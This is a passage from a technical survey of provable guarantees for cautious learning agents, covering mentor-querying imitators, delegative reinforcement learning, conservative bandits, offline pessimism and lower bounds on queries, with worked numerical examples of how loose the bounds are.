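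The imitator is very cautious during the learning period. After 1,000 steps of one run, it had seen 44 of the mentor's choices for the second client, and nearly all the weight for that client's tastes was on a single pattern. That pattern gave one combination of instructions a probability of 22%. But another pattern, with about a four-millionth of the weight, was still in the top set and gave the combination 11%, so the imitator used 11%. Given the posterior at that step, the imitator would still have queried on about 63% of this client's requests.

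The proof is also loose. It allows for up to 1/α models in the top set, which is 10^14 here, although only 531,441 exist. Using the actual number requires no new idea and reduces S from 2 × 10^50 to about 10^42, which is still too large to be useful. The bound remains loose even when w is nearly 1, so that the imitator has almost nothing left to learn. With 17 actions and a 1% risk, S is then still about 6 × 10^8 and the ceiling is vacuous for the first 5,000 years of work, so the difficulty of the example cannot explain this part of the gap.

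Closely similar models are less of a problem than one might expect. Suppose a mentor chooses between two options with a fair coin, and a rival model puts the odds at 51 to 49. Reducing the rival's weight to 10^−14 takes about 160,000 queries. Because the two models differ so little, the imitator queries on only 1% of decisions, so the process takes 16 million decisions. The query rate stays below most break-even rates throughout, and those decisions add only 16 to the sum of cubes.

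The rival hypotheses that lead to many queries or errors are those that agree with the mentor perfectly for a long time and then differ sharply, each at a different time. The argument about pre-training depends on the same kind of hypothesis.

### A head start from the mentor

Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on 1/w^4 disappointing and suggest reducing it through pre-training by the mentor, which Cohen and Hutter also proposed for the pessimistic agent. If half the models confidently predict one action and half another, each decision roughly doubles the true model's weight, so twenty such decisions would be enough to pick out one model from half a million.

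They also describe when this fails. Suppose there are 1,000 models of equal weight: the truth, and 999 rivals that each differ from it at a single step, the first rival at step 1, the second at step 2, and so on. The first demonstration eliminates one rival, which raises the truth's weight from 1/1,000 to 1/999. After 500 demonstrations, its weight has only doubled, to 1/500. An imitator without pre-training does no better, since it must query at each of the 999 steps where a rival might be right. Whether real mentors give rise to such rivals is disputed.

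Even this unfavourable case requires only about as many queries as there are rivals, so the number grows in proportion to 1/w rather than 1/w^4. Cohen and colleagues allow that they may have missed a better rate that needs no further assumptions.

Pre-training improves the agent more than it improves the guarantee. In the table, pre-training that raised w from 1/531,441 to 1/2 would move the travel agency from the third row to the second. That would improve the bound by more than twenty orders of magnitude, but the bound would still be vacuous for the first 8 billion decisions. Most of that number comes from requiring a 1% risk, which pre-training does not change.

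### Errors while the imitator acts alone

Making few queries is useful only if the imitator also makes good decisions between them. Theorem 3 limits how bad those decisions can be. As long as the truth stays in the top set, the imitator's own action probabilities never differ from the mentor's by more than θ, so the sum of the cubed differences has nearly the same bound S.

A small error can still change what happens later, so Cohen and colleagues also compare whole histories, assuming that neither the environment nor the mentor reacts to who made a decision. A client who treated the imitator's messages differently from the mentor's would break this assumption. Counting its queries, the imitator is at most 1 + θ times as likely as the mentor to take any given action. Multiplying these factors over t steps bounds how much more likely a bad event can become when the imitator replaces the mentor.

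Theorem 5's bound is extremely weak for ordinary risks. Its exact form implies that the bound on a bad event's probability falls below 1 only if the mentor would cause the event with probability less than e^(−N), where N is the upper limit on queries, T^(2/3) · S^(1/3). In the travel agency, N is about 6 × 10^19. The theorem therefore gives no useful bound for an event that the mentor would cause once in a million runs, or even once in 10^1000 runs.

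Part of this weakness comes from the proof method. An agent that queried at every step would reproduce the mentor's behaviour exactly, but with θ = 1 the factor 1 + θ doubles the allowance at each step. Querying therefore loosens the bound, even though it is the safest thing the agent can do.

The guarantee is excellent for events that the mentor would never cause, and it holds from the first step. If the mentor never takes an action in some situation, the true model assigns it zero probability, so the lowest value in the top set is zero and the imitator never takes it either. In the travel agency, this protects a client who insists on a Michelin star unless the true model drops out of the top set, which has a probability of about 5 in a billion. Cohen and colleagues think such cases matter most, because a mentor who never does something might have an arbitrarily good reason. The imitator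 does not need to know the reason, and the protection does not depend on S.

### Taking the mentor's choices as evidence of safety

In delegative reinforcement learning, Kosoy aims for the best possible policy rather than the mentor's, and assumes much more. The world has finitely many states, and the agent knows how much reward each one yields. The agent also has N hypotheses, one of which is true, each describing how the world responds to actions and how the mentor behaves. Under every hypothesis, the mentor is "sane", meaning it never takes an action that destroys value in the long run, and in every state it has a probability above some ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long run.

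The agent divides time into intervals. At the start of each interval, it samples a hypothesis from its current beliefs and adopts the best policy for that hypothesis. Before every action, it checks whether the mentor might take that action under every hypothesis it still holds. If so, the action is safe, because a sane mentor never enters a trap. If even one hypothesis implies that the mentor would never take the action, the agent queries the mentor. It discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η, since otherwise it could keep querying indefinitely because of a single improbable hypothesis.

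An agent that queried its mentor forever would not meet Kosoy's standard. If every action is safe, a mentor who picks actions at random still counts as sane, and an agent that always deferred to that mentor would get far less reward than it could.

The limit on queries follows from how much the agent learns from each one. When the agent queries about an action it wants to take, it assigns at least η of its belief to hypotheses under which the mentor would never take that action, and at least η to hypotheses under which the mentor takes it with probability above ε. Watching the mentor is therefore informative whichever hypotheses are right, and Kosoy shows that the expected information gain is at least a fixed amount, roughly ηε/e for small ε. The agent starts with only ln N of uncertainty, so the expected number of queries over its lifetime, averaged over the hypotheses, is at most about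 e · ln N / (ηε).

For example, with ten hypotheses, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.001, the exact form of the bound limits the agent to about 61,000 queries, unless it discards the true hypothesis, which is a risk of one or two percent. Over a million decisions, that is a query rate of about 6%, well below the break-even rate of one in six. Unlike the earlier proofs, this one covers a realistic working life, though only for ten hypotheses.

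The list of hypotheses can't grow much longer, because η has to shrink in proportion to 1/N to keep the risk constant, which makes the query bound grow a little faster than N. The bound is about 1.2 million queries with 100 hypotheses and about 18 billion with 531,441, the number in the travel agency example. It still grows far more slowly than 1/w^4.

These results all depend on the mentor never risking a trap. The agent only checks whether the mentor's probability of taking an action is above zero. If the mentor would take an action that leads to a trap once in a billion times, the agent may treat that action as approved and take it whenever the hypothesis it has drawn recommends it. The imitator, by contrast, makes the mentor's rare mistakes only about as often as the mentor does.

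Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, gave an earlier version of the result that also allows for "corrupt" states, where both the mentor and the reward signal become unreliable. The mentor must avoid these states too. Kosoy concedes that this requirement is unrealistic for humans, and that it rules out modelling the use of AI to prevent catastrophes, because the mentor must already be able to avoid every catastrophe.

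In a comment on the same post, Michael Cohen objected that the result seemed to apply only to ergodic environments, in which the agent can always get back to where it was, which would make the result useless for traps. But the line Cohen quoted only requires that the agent can reach every state from the starting point, and a trap meets that condition.

### Few queries are not the same as good work

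The regret bound is much weaker than the bound on queries. A discount factor of γ means that roughly the first 1/(1 − γ) decisions count. With γ = 0.999999, this effective horizon is a million decisions. As a share of the maximum possible reward, the regret is at most

C · [N^6 · ln N · (1/ε + |A|) · (t + 1) · (1 − γ)]^(1/4).

Here t is the reward lost to a recoverable mistake, in units of the maximum reward for one decision, and C is a constant whose value Kosoy doesn't give. The formula holds once γ is close enough to 1. If n is the effective horizon, the total reward lost grows no faster than n^(3/4), and the number of queries grows no faster than n^(1/4). An earlier variant had a regret bound of order n^(2/3), under the stronger assumption that the best action is always the mentor's most likely choice.

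Suppose C is 1, which is only a guess. With ten hypotheses, four actions, ε = 0.1, and recoverable mistakes that reduce reward by nine decisions' worth, the bound is vacuous until the effective horizon exceeds about 320 million decisions. It guarantees a loss of less than 10% only when the horizon exceeds 3 × 10^12 decisions. Doubling the number of hypotheses multiplies both horizons by more than 64.

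For the small example with a million decisions, Kosoy's proof supports the conclusion that the agent probably avoids traps and does not ask too often. An operator would also want the agent to do the job well by then, which the proof does not establish. The agent might spend years on safe but mediocre actions while it works out which hypothesis is true.

Plaut and colleagues note that "no-regret" in Kosoy's paper means that average regret goes to zero as the discount factor γ goes to 1. The bound doesn't establish that average regret per step falls as a single agent gains experience. The agent is "not anytime", as Kosoy puts it, because the designer has to set the threshold η and the length of the intervals to suit the discount factor. The limit is therefore taken over a series of different agents, each more patient than the one before.

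For any single agent, the bound limits the discounted total of losses but does not restrict when they occur. With an effective horizon of a million decisions, a guarantee of at most 10% regret would allow the agent to earn nothing for the first 105,000 decisions, or about ten months of work, and perform perfectly afterwards. It would also allow almost any behaviour after ten million decisions, because everything beyond that point carries less than 0.005% of the weight. An operator therefore cannot use the bound to predict how the agent will perform in its second year. In practice, the agent's performance probably improves as its beliefs sharpen, but that would need a separate proof.

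### Later work

In 2025, Plaut and colleagues knew of only two papers that use outside help to bound regret on reward in worlds with traps, one by Kosoy and one by Maillard and others from 2019. In the 2019 paper, the agent can ask for trial runs from its current state, and the regret bound depends on how harmful an irreversible action can be. Plaut and colleagues observe in their paper on avoiding catastrophe that both the regret and the number of trial runs can, in the worst case, grow in proportion to the horizon.

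They object that Bayesian agents in general need a prior that contains the truth, or something close to it, and a posterior that someone can compute. A finite list of hypotheses solves both problems, but they consider such a list unrealistic in many settings. They also object to the finite set of states, because an agent with enough time could query in every state, whereas in real life the same situation never occurs twice. They add that Kosoy's regret bound grows linearly with the number of states, but the published formula contains no such term. The bound grows mainly with the number of hypotheses, through the factor N^6, and Kosoy left bounds in terms of states and actions to future work.

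The 2025 result by Plaut and colleagues does not need a posterior over world-models and allows infinitely many states. It instead assumes that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one, and that the agent can measure how similar two situations are. It does not tighten Kosoy's bound or the imitator's in the setting each was proved for.

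## Finite-time bounds in more structured settings

The Bayesian bounds grow with the number of hypotheses an agent must tell apart. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues replace the list of hypotheses with a measure of how similar two situations are. Their explicit rates for queries and regret depend mainly on how many numbers it takes to describe a situation.

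### Advice that carries over to similar cases

At each step the agent receives an input, described by n numbers, and either picks an action or queries a mentor. The payoff of an action is the probability that it causes no catastrophe (an irreparable error) at that step, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs over all T steps is therefore the probability that no catastrophe happens. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers and never sees a payoff, because in practice people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how probable it was.

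Most work in learning theory requires only that the average regret per step go to zero, which is too weak here. An agent that adds a 0.1% chance of catastrophe to each of a million steps has a tiny average regret, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about e^−1000. Plaut and colleagues require the total regret to go to zero as the number of steps T grows.

Their central assumption, local generalization, is that the mentor's advice carries over to similar inputs. If the agent faces input x and takes the mentor's action for x′ instead of its action for x, the payoff changes by at most L times the distance between the two inputs, for some constant L. Suppose the inputs are spots on X-rays, measured by size, and L is 0.01 per millimetre. An agent that applies the mentor's advice about a 3 mm spot to a 3.1 mm spot then lowers its chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.001.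 If the danger jumps at 3 mm, the assumption fails for size in millimetres and would hold only under an encoding that puts the two spots far apart.

The agent doesn't need to know L or the encoding, but it does need to know how far a new input is from its earlier queries. Plaut and colleagues compare this to the well-studied problem of detecting unfamiliar inputs, and leave open whether standard detectors measure a suitable kind of distance. They also prove that the guarantee fails without local generalization, even if the mentor's policy is easy to learn.

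They also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known, learnable class. One measure of learnability is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the policies in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For example, the class of all policies of the form "order a biopsy if the spot is larger than some cut-off" has VC dimension 1, because these policies can give either answer for any single spot, but given two spots, none of them orders a biopsy for only the smaller one.

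For a class with a finite VC dimension, the guarantee also requires the inputs to be "smooth", meaning that no small region of inputs is too probable. Otherwise an adversary could keep presenting spots between the largest one known to be harmless and the smallest one known to need a biopsy, and the agent could go on making mistakes forever. If the inputs may be adversarial, the guarantee instead assumes a finite Littlestone dimension, which roughly limits the number of mistakes that such an adversary can force. Cut-off rules fail this stricter test. Plaut and colleagues show that the problem is still solvable for some classes that fail it, but they don't know whether a finite VC dimension is always enough. (For policy classes in general, the paper has an impossibility theorem.)

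### A weighted vote with two reasons to ask

The algorithm starts with a finite set of candidate policies that approximates the whole class, and gives each the same weight. At every step, with probability p, it queries the mentor and lowers the weight of each candidate that would have answered differently. On the other steps, it draws a candidate with probability proportional to its weight and finds the nearest stored query in which the mentor chose the action that candidate proposes. If that query is farther away than a threshold distance r, the algorithm queries the mentor, takes the mentor's action and stores the answer. Otherwise it takes the candidate's action.

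The random queries limit how many mistakes the agent makes, since candidates that often disagree with the mentor lose their weight. The distance check limits how bad each mistake can be. When the agent acts alone, the mentor has already approved the same action in a situation within distance r, so by local generalization the action lowers the payoff by at most L·r. With L = 1 and r = 0.001, fifty mistakes reduce the total payoff by at most 0.05.

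Counting the queries that the distance check triggers is harder because the stored inputs can be less than r apart, so the size of the space alone doesn't limit how many there are. This happens because the agent compares an input only with earlier queries that led to the action it is now considering. If the mentor ordered a biopsy for a spot and the agent later draws a candidate that would ignore an identical spot, the agent asks again. Plaut and colleagues solve this by noting that such repeats happen only when the drawn candidate is wrong, and they have already bounded how often that happens.

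For a horizon of T steps, they set the parameters so that the total regret is of order

T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T

and the number of queries is of order

T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)),

up to a further logarithm. This is a query rate of T^(−1/(4n+2)). Leaving out constants and logarithms, the ceiling on the query rate over a million decisions is 10% if one number describes each input. With ten numbers it is 72%, and it takes about 10^42 decisions to bring it down to 10%.

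These are upper bounds, so they don't show that a cautious agent has to ask this often. A better algorithm or an easier task might need far fewer queries. This particular algorithm's actual query rate will be close to 72%, though, because the designer sets p to T^(−1/(4n+2)) and the agent makes random queries at that rate however easy the task is. The designer could choose a lower p, but the bound on total regret would rise. With ten numbers per input and a million decisions, reducing p to 10% in the way the theorem allows raises the bound from about 0.5 × L to about 40 × L. Total regret is a sum of probabilities of catastrophe, so the second bound is vacuous unless L is very small.

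The algorithm also requires a lot of computation, because it updates every candidate policy. With one number per input, a million decisions and a VC dimension of 1, the bound on the number of candidates is 410,000. Raising the VC dimension to 3 increases the bound to about 7 × 10^16.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may be of little use. In the follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues extend the result to agents that should also earn reward in environments with traps, such as Heaven or Hell. The algorithm again follows the mentor's past answers and asks when a state is unfamiliar. Local generalization now also requires that taking the mentor's action for a similar state lead to nearly the same probabilities for the next state.

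The proof splits the regret into what the agent loses by choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the states it visits, and what it loses by ending up in worse states. The second loss can be large because a single slip can put the agent in a bad state for the rest of the run. But the agent loses at most one unit of reward for each remaining step. If the total probability of such slips is at most R, the regret is at most about (T + 1) × R. Under the earlier kind of guarantee, R goes to zero as T grows, so the regret per step does too.

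For this argument to work, R must cover every kind of slip, including those nobody has identified as dangerous. It does, because the agent never observes payoffs, so its behaviour cannot depend on them. A single run therefore satisfies the catastrophe bound simultaneously for all payoff functions that fit the assumptions, and we can choose the payoff function afterwards to represent the transitions that matter.

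The number of queries is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), and the regret on reward is of that order times log T. The query rate is lower than in the original paper because the new proof bounds the number of mistakes more tightly. If the agent queries at random on a share p of its steps, the new bound is proportional to 1/p rather than 1/p².

| Numbers describing each input | Query rate over a million decisions, original | Query rate over a million decisions, follow-up | Decisions until 10%, original | Decisions until 10%, follow-up |
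|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 10^6 | 10^4 |
| 2 | 25% | 10% | 10^10 | 10^6 |
| 3 | 37% | 18% | 10^14 | 10^8 |
| 5 | 53% | 32% | 10^22 | 10^12 |
| 10 | 72% | 53% | 10^42 | 10^22 |

With two numbers per input, the follow-up's upper bound reaches the break-even rate of one in six after about 47,000 decisions, or less than five months at one decision a minute. With three numbers it takes 14 years, and with ten it takes about 10^17 decisions.

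The table omits constants and a logarithm, which could make the bounds much looser. Including the logarithm raises the upper bound on lost reward in the top row of the follow-up from 3% to 44%. The query bound also contains the diameter of the visited region raised to the power n. If ten features each range from 0 to 1, the diameter can be as large as √10, so this factor can reach 100,000.

Plaut and colleagues describe their bounds as "only barely sublinear" when the dimension n is large, and say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. The bounds are weak because the agent has to cover an n-dimensional space with queries. Traps may contribute little to this weakness, since Ortner and Ryabko (2012) obtained a regret bound with the same exponent for environments where every error is recoverable.

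An open-ended agent would have trouble meeting most of the assumptions. One is that a few numbers can describe each input, which might hold for a spot on an X-ray but hardly for a request to an office assistant. The agent must also see the full state of its environment, measure distances perfectly and know a class of policies that includes the mentor's. The mentor must follow one fixed policy.

More structure can remove the exponential dependence on n. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives an explicit finite-horizon regret bound for an agent that learns when to buy an expert's answer and how to correct it. The part of the bound for estimating the risk of deciding without the expert grows roughly as the square root of n·T·log T. With ten features and a million decisions, that is about 15,000 before constants, or 1.5% of the horizon. The terms for estimating the risk after a query depend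 only on the number of answers the agent buys, so learning how to use the answers adds little regret if the agent rarely asks.

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut study an agent that can abstain but has no mentor. They obtain sublinear regret for any fixed distribution of inputs, even though a single action can be arbitrarily harmful. A fixed distribution is a strong assumption for an agent whose work changes from year to year.

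### Exploring on a budget

Caution can sacrifice much less reward when no single mistake is irreparable. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of options with unknown average rewards, and no choice affects the later ones. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) adds a default option and requires that, at every moment, the learner's total expected reward so far be at least a share 1 − α of what the default would have earned. Its example is a fictional company that wants to try new versions of its website but can't afford to be more than 10% behind its usual revenue at any time.

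The learner treats the permitted loss as a budget. Suppose the default earns 0.5 on average and α is 10%. Each use of the default then adds 0.05 to the budget, and trying an option that might earn nothing uses up 0.45, so nine uses of the default allow one experiment.

The algorithm, Conservative UCB, estimates a range for each option's average reward. It optimistically picks the option with the highest upper limit, because that option might be the best. Before using it, the algorithm makes a pessimistic estimate of the budget by assuming that every option tried so far, and this one, is only as good as its lower limit. If the estimated budget stays at zero or above, the algorithm uses the option, and otherwise it uses the default. As the ranges narrow, the pessimistic estimate improves and the default becomes less necessary.

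A simpler method would use only the default until the budget could absorb any later losses, and then explore freely. This multiplies the regret by a factor of order 1/(αμ₀), where μ₀ is the default's average reward. Conservative UCB only adds to the regret, and the added amount is of order

K·L / (α·μ₀).

Here K is the number of alternatives to the default, and L is now a logarithmic term that sets the width of the ranges. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from the factor L.

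Unlike the bounds for agents with mentors, this one has explicit constants. In the example that Wu and colleagues simulated, the default earns 0.5, one alternative earns 0.6 and three earn 0.4, with α at 10%. If we allow a 1% chance of failure and use their simplest formula for L, the theorem limits the learner to 285,000 uses of the default in a million decisions. Its total regret is at most 34,000, of which 28,000 comes from caution. Always using the default would give a regret of 100,000. From about 317,000 decisions onwards, the bound on the learner's regret is lower than the regret from always using the default.

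The total loss from caution grows with L, but a horizon a thousand times longer raises it by only 44%.

Whether a use of the default counts as a query depends on what the default is. Running an existing program takes no one's time, so it isn't a query. If the default is a human expert who makes the decision, 285,000 uses in a million decisions is a query rate of 28%, and the ceiling on that rate falls to one in six only after about 1.8 million decisions.

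The result relies heavily on the average rewards staying fixed. Wu and colleagues also consider the case where an adversary may choose the rewards of the alternatives at every step. With the same numbers, their bound on the loss from caution is about 120 million, which is vacuous for a million decisions. They don't know whether the bound is so large because the problem is really that hard or because their proof is loose.

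### What the budget does not protect against

A constraint on the running total lets earlier good results offset a run of bad ones. In the same example, after 100,000 uses of the default, the constraint would allow more than 11,000 consecutive decisions that earn nothing. A company may be able to accept this, but a hospital could not.

Some later versions use stricter constraints. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the constraint to the rewards the learner receives instead of their expected values, and assumes that the baseline has a known, constant reward. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires the learner to stay near the baseline in every round, so it can't use surplus reward from earlier rounds to offset later losses. The learner must also know in every round what the baseline would do and what reward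 it would receive.

Traps are a more basic problem. In a bandit problem, the learner can always return to the baseline, which is as good as before. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains why this is not true when actions change later situations, because the reward from a policy then depends on the state in which the learner starts to follow it. Returning to the baseline may not add to the budget, and if the learner has entered a trap, following the baseline will not get it out. The paper notes that a learner cannot guarantee that its actual rewards never fall below the baseline's.

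The baseline's reward may also be uncertain. Wu and colleagues show that having to learn it barely changes their bound, and *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) handles an unknown baseline when the options vary from round to round and reward is a linear function of their features. Cheng (2026), in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, points out that a learner can be too cautious if it compares the alternative's worst case with the baseline's best case. When the same unknown factor affects both equally, this comparison counts the uncertainty twice, even though the factor has no effect on which is better. Cheng's method bounds the difference directly, and in experiments it falls back on the baseline much less often.

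### A constant can still be very large

*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) studies a learner that shows a user two items at a time and finds out only which one the user prefers. Over time, the better item of each pair must be nearly as good as what a trusted baseline would have shown.

They prove that the safety test from the 2016 work on linear rewards can fail if a designer applies it unchanged to comparison feedback. Comparisons show how much better one item is than another, but not how good either is. The old test needs a lower bound on the absolute value of the learner's choices, and in some cases no number of comparisons provides one. The learner then keeps using the baseline, and its regret grows in proportion to the horizon. Like the pessimistic agent, it stays cautious if its observations have no bearing on the outcomes it is guarding against.

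Deb and colleagues instead base the test on differences. They also change the fallback so that the learner shows the baseline item next to the promising item it knows least about, because showing the baseline against itself would be safe but would teach the learner nothing.

For linear utilities, they prove that the loss from caution does not grow with the horizon, and they give a formula for the latest round in which the learner can fall back. Suppose there are ten features, the items' feature vectors and the vector of true weights have length at most 1, and the best item beats the baseline in at most 62% of comparisons. With α at 5%, a 5% chance of failure and a standard choice for the remaining parameter, the formula gives about 8 billion rounds. At one round a minute during working hours, that would take about 67,000 years.

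Their simulations were far more favourable. Over 10,000 rounds with ten features, the cautious learner's regret was 1.39 times that of an unconstrained learner, while always showing the baseline produced 3.5 times the cautious learner's regret. On average across runs, the cautious learner's total score never fell below 99.1% of the baseline's, well above the required 95%. The unconstrained learner's score fell to 84% and stayed below 95% for about the first 100 rounds. In a second set of simulations, with more general utilities, the cautious learner's regret was 2.69 times the unconstrained learner's.

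But the simulated learner was less cautious than the one in the theorem. After tuning, Deb and colleagues set its confidence ranges to 5% of the theoretical width, so the proof does not guarantee the safety observed in these runs.

*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) bounds the expected loss relative to a fixed baseline by an amount that grows logarithmically with the horizon. The baseline is a probability distribution that covers the available options, so the learner gains information about the alternatives even while following it. Following a human mentor with fixed habits may provide less of this information, because the mentor may never try most of the options.

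### Learning from a log

The finite-sample case for pessimism is clearest when the agent cannot experiment or ask for help and must choose a policy from records of past decisions. Suppose a log contains 10,000 uses of a familiar option, which succeeded 60% of the time, and one use each of 100 other options, each with a true success rate of 10%. At least one of these 100 will almost certainly have succeeded on its only trial. An agent that picks the option with the highest average in the log will then choose one of those, and will succeed only 10% of the time.

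A pessimistic agent subtracts a penalty from each option's average, with larger penalties for options with fewer records. A standard formula, with a 1% chance of failure across all 101 options, gives a penalty of 0.02 for the familiar option and 2.2 for each of the others, so the agent chooses the familiar one.

The general guarantee is that, if the penalties are large enough, the agent's loss is at most twice the penalty on the best option, however poorly the log covers the others. With such penalties, the chosen option is worth at least its penalized average. The agent chose the option with the highest penalized average, so this is at least as high as the best option's. The best option's penalized average is at most twice its penalty below its true value. Keeping the loss below 0.1 takes about 2,000 records of the best option with 100 rival options, and about 3,800 with a million.

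*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2021) extends this argument to sequences of decisions. The loss of its pessimistic method is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path. The log has to cover the situations the best policy would reach, but not all those that other policies would reach.

In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) examine how a pessimistic learner's error depends on who made the decisions in its log. For one-step decisions in varying situations, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/N if an expert made all N recorded decisions, and 1/√N if the log is more mixed. Ignoring constants, 10,000 records would give an error of 0.01% in the first case and 1% in the second. The method achieves these rates without information about which kind of log it has.

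These bounds are small enough to matter within a working life, and a log of work that people did anyway takes up none of the mentor's time. But the bounds assume the agent will face the same kinds of situations as those in the log, under the same rules. An open-ended agent will meet situations that nobody has recorded, and the penalties there stay large until somebody supplies new data. The agent may also never discover an option better than anything in the log.

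A log could still shorten the period in which an agent has to ask for help. Plaut and colleagues start their agent with no data. They expect an initial data set to improve their bounds significantly, because the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space with its own queries, but they leave the proof to future work.

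## Lower bounds: how slowly caution must fade when many hypotheses are possible

Many of the upper bounds on queries so far are enormous, but the travel agency example suggests that much of their size comes from loose proofs, so better mathematics could reduce them. A lower bound, by contrast, is a number of queries or errors that every algorithm, however clever, must incur in at least one case the assumptions allow. An ordinary job may still involve far fewer queries or errors than that worst case.

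### The price of never being wrong

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, study a learner that must never give a wrong answer. An adversary presents inputs one at a time. For each input, the learner either answers or says "I don't know", which is in effect a query that reveals the right answer. The true rule belongs to a known list H of |H| hypotheses.

The obvious method is to keep every hypothesis that fits the answers so far, predict when they all agree, and query when they don't. Each query eliminates at least one hypothesis, so the learner makes at most |H| − 1 queries. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one patron starts fights and another, if present, prevents them. With 20 patrons there are 380 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the owner can predict every fight after at most 379 queries, even though more than a million groups could turn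 up.

For some lists of hypotheses, no method does better. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum show this in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, using hypotheses that each single out one input. Suppose that exactly one of a million parcels contains a bomb. Each harmless parcel eliminates only one hypothesis, so a learner that must never be wrong may have to ask 999,999 times. If it is allowed one mistake, it can call every parcel harmless until it is wrong, and it never has to ask.

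If mistakes are acceptable, a learner can follow the majority of the hypotheses it hasn't yet ruled out, whatever list it starts with. Each mistake then rules out at least half of those remaining, so a learner that starts with |H| hypotheses makes at most log₂|H| mistakes, which is fewer than 20 for a million hypotheses.

Allowing the learner a small probability of error saves far fewer questions than allowing it one error. Suppose it may be wrong with a probability of 1%, whichever parcel holds the bomb. Any parcel might hold the bomb, so the learner can call each one harmless without asking at most 1% of the time. In the worst case, it still has to ask about roughly 990,000 parcels. Safety guarantees for cautious agents usually allow a small probability of failure like this.

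The number of hypotheses matters less than their structure. Li and colleagues describe a traveller who wants to predict the cost of each road in a network, where the cost is a weighted sum of three known features and the weights are unknown. Infinitely many sets of weights are possible, but the traveller needs at most three observations, because the costs of three suitably different roads determine all the others. With d features, the traveller needs at most d observations. Random variation in the answers increases the number of queries needed. By their formula, estimating a coin's probability of heads to within one percentage point, with 99% confidence, takes up to about 26,500 queries, though this is an upper bound, not a lower bound.

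### What a few mistakes buy

Between these extremes, a learner may have a small budget of mistakes. Sayedi and colleagues show that with k permitted mistakes it needs at most

(k + 1) · |H|^(1/(k+1))

queries. With one permitted mistake and a million hypotheses, the learner follows the majority if fewer than 1,000 hypotheses disagree, and otherwise asks. Each query eliminates at least 1,000 hypotheses, so there are at most 1,000 queries before the mistake. The mistake leaves fewer than 1,000 hypotheses, which takes at most another 1,000 queries. By adjusting the threshold as it goes, the learner can reduce the total from 2,000 to about √(2|H|), or 1,414.

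The problem is equivalent to the well-known puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. Someone with one egg has to try every floor in turn, while someone with two can skip floors until the first egg breaks.

Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, found the exact minimum for deterministic learners (those that don't randomize). For a list of cut-off rules, such as "order a biopsy if the spot is larger than 3 mm", the worst-case number of queries and mistakes together is the largest t for which

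C(t,0) + C(t,1) + … + C(t,k+1) ≤ |H|,

where C(t,i) is the number of ways to choose i items from t. They also prove that no list of the same length is harder. The table applies the formula to a million cut-offs. Its last two columns show how long it takes for these costly decisions to fall to one in six of the total, at one decision a minute.

| Mistakes permitted | Queries and mistakes in the worst case | Decisions until one in six | Working time |
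|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 | 6 million | 50 years |
| 1 | 1,413 | 8,500 | 18 days |
| 2 | 181 | 1,100 | 2 days |
| 3 | 70 | 420 | 7 hours |
| 5 | 31 | 190 | 3 hours |

Allowing one mistake thus reduces the cost by a factor of about 700. But the adversary chooses when the mistake happens, and if a mistake can lead into a trap, the agent is allowed none and only the top row applies.

Sometimes the learner can make only harmless mistakes. Sayedi and colleagues analyse rules of the form "positive if at least one of certain unknown features is present". Suppose a diner is allergic to some of 100 ingredients, and a dish is dangerous if it contains any of them. There are 2^100 possible combinations of allergies. If a dish contains exactly one ingredient of unknown status and the others are known to be safe, the learner asks. If it contains two or more, the learner calls the dish dangerous.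 The learner is wrong only when it rejects a harmless dish. Each query settles the status of one ingredient and each mistake clears at least two, so the total number of queries and mistakes is at most 100. For the closely related rule that every one of certain features must be present, Li and colleagues find that avoiding both kinds of mistake takes roughly 2^50 queries.

This depends on somebody telling the learner that the rejected dish was harmless. When an agent refuses to act, it often gets no such correction, as with the pessimistic agent that never tries the better option.

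### When the mentor makes an exception

All these counts assume that one hypothesis on the list is exactly right. Zhang and Chaudhuri also consider the case where the truth differs from some hypothesis on up to *l* inputs. In that case, no finite number of queries can guarantee fewer than *l* mistakes, even if the list has only one hypothesis.

For example, suppose an assistant knows what its mentor would do in every situation except at most one, and nobody knows which one. An assistant that must never be wrong has to ask about every new situation forever, because any of them could be the exception. The result also holds for learners that randomize.

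With a million hypotheses and one possible exception, Zhang and Chaudhuri's upper bound on queries and mistakes is 5.4 million if the learner may be wrong once, and about 8,200 if it may be wrong twice. Realizability therefore matters to whether queries can vanish. A human mentor will surely make an exception eventually, and a zero-mistake guarantee needs a model class that already includes that exception.

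### Random inputs and hostile ones

The adversary in these examples chooses every input. If the inputs arrive at random from a fixed distribution, the learner can easily learn a cut-off rule without making any mistakes, by asking only when a new spot falls between the known harmless spots and the known dangerous ones. The probability that the t-th spot falls there is at most 2/t, because it must then be the closest spot so far on one side of the cut-off, and at most two of the t spots can be. Over a million decisions, the learner asks fewer than 30 queries on average, even with infinitely many possible cut-offs.

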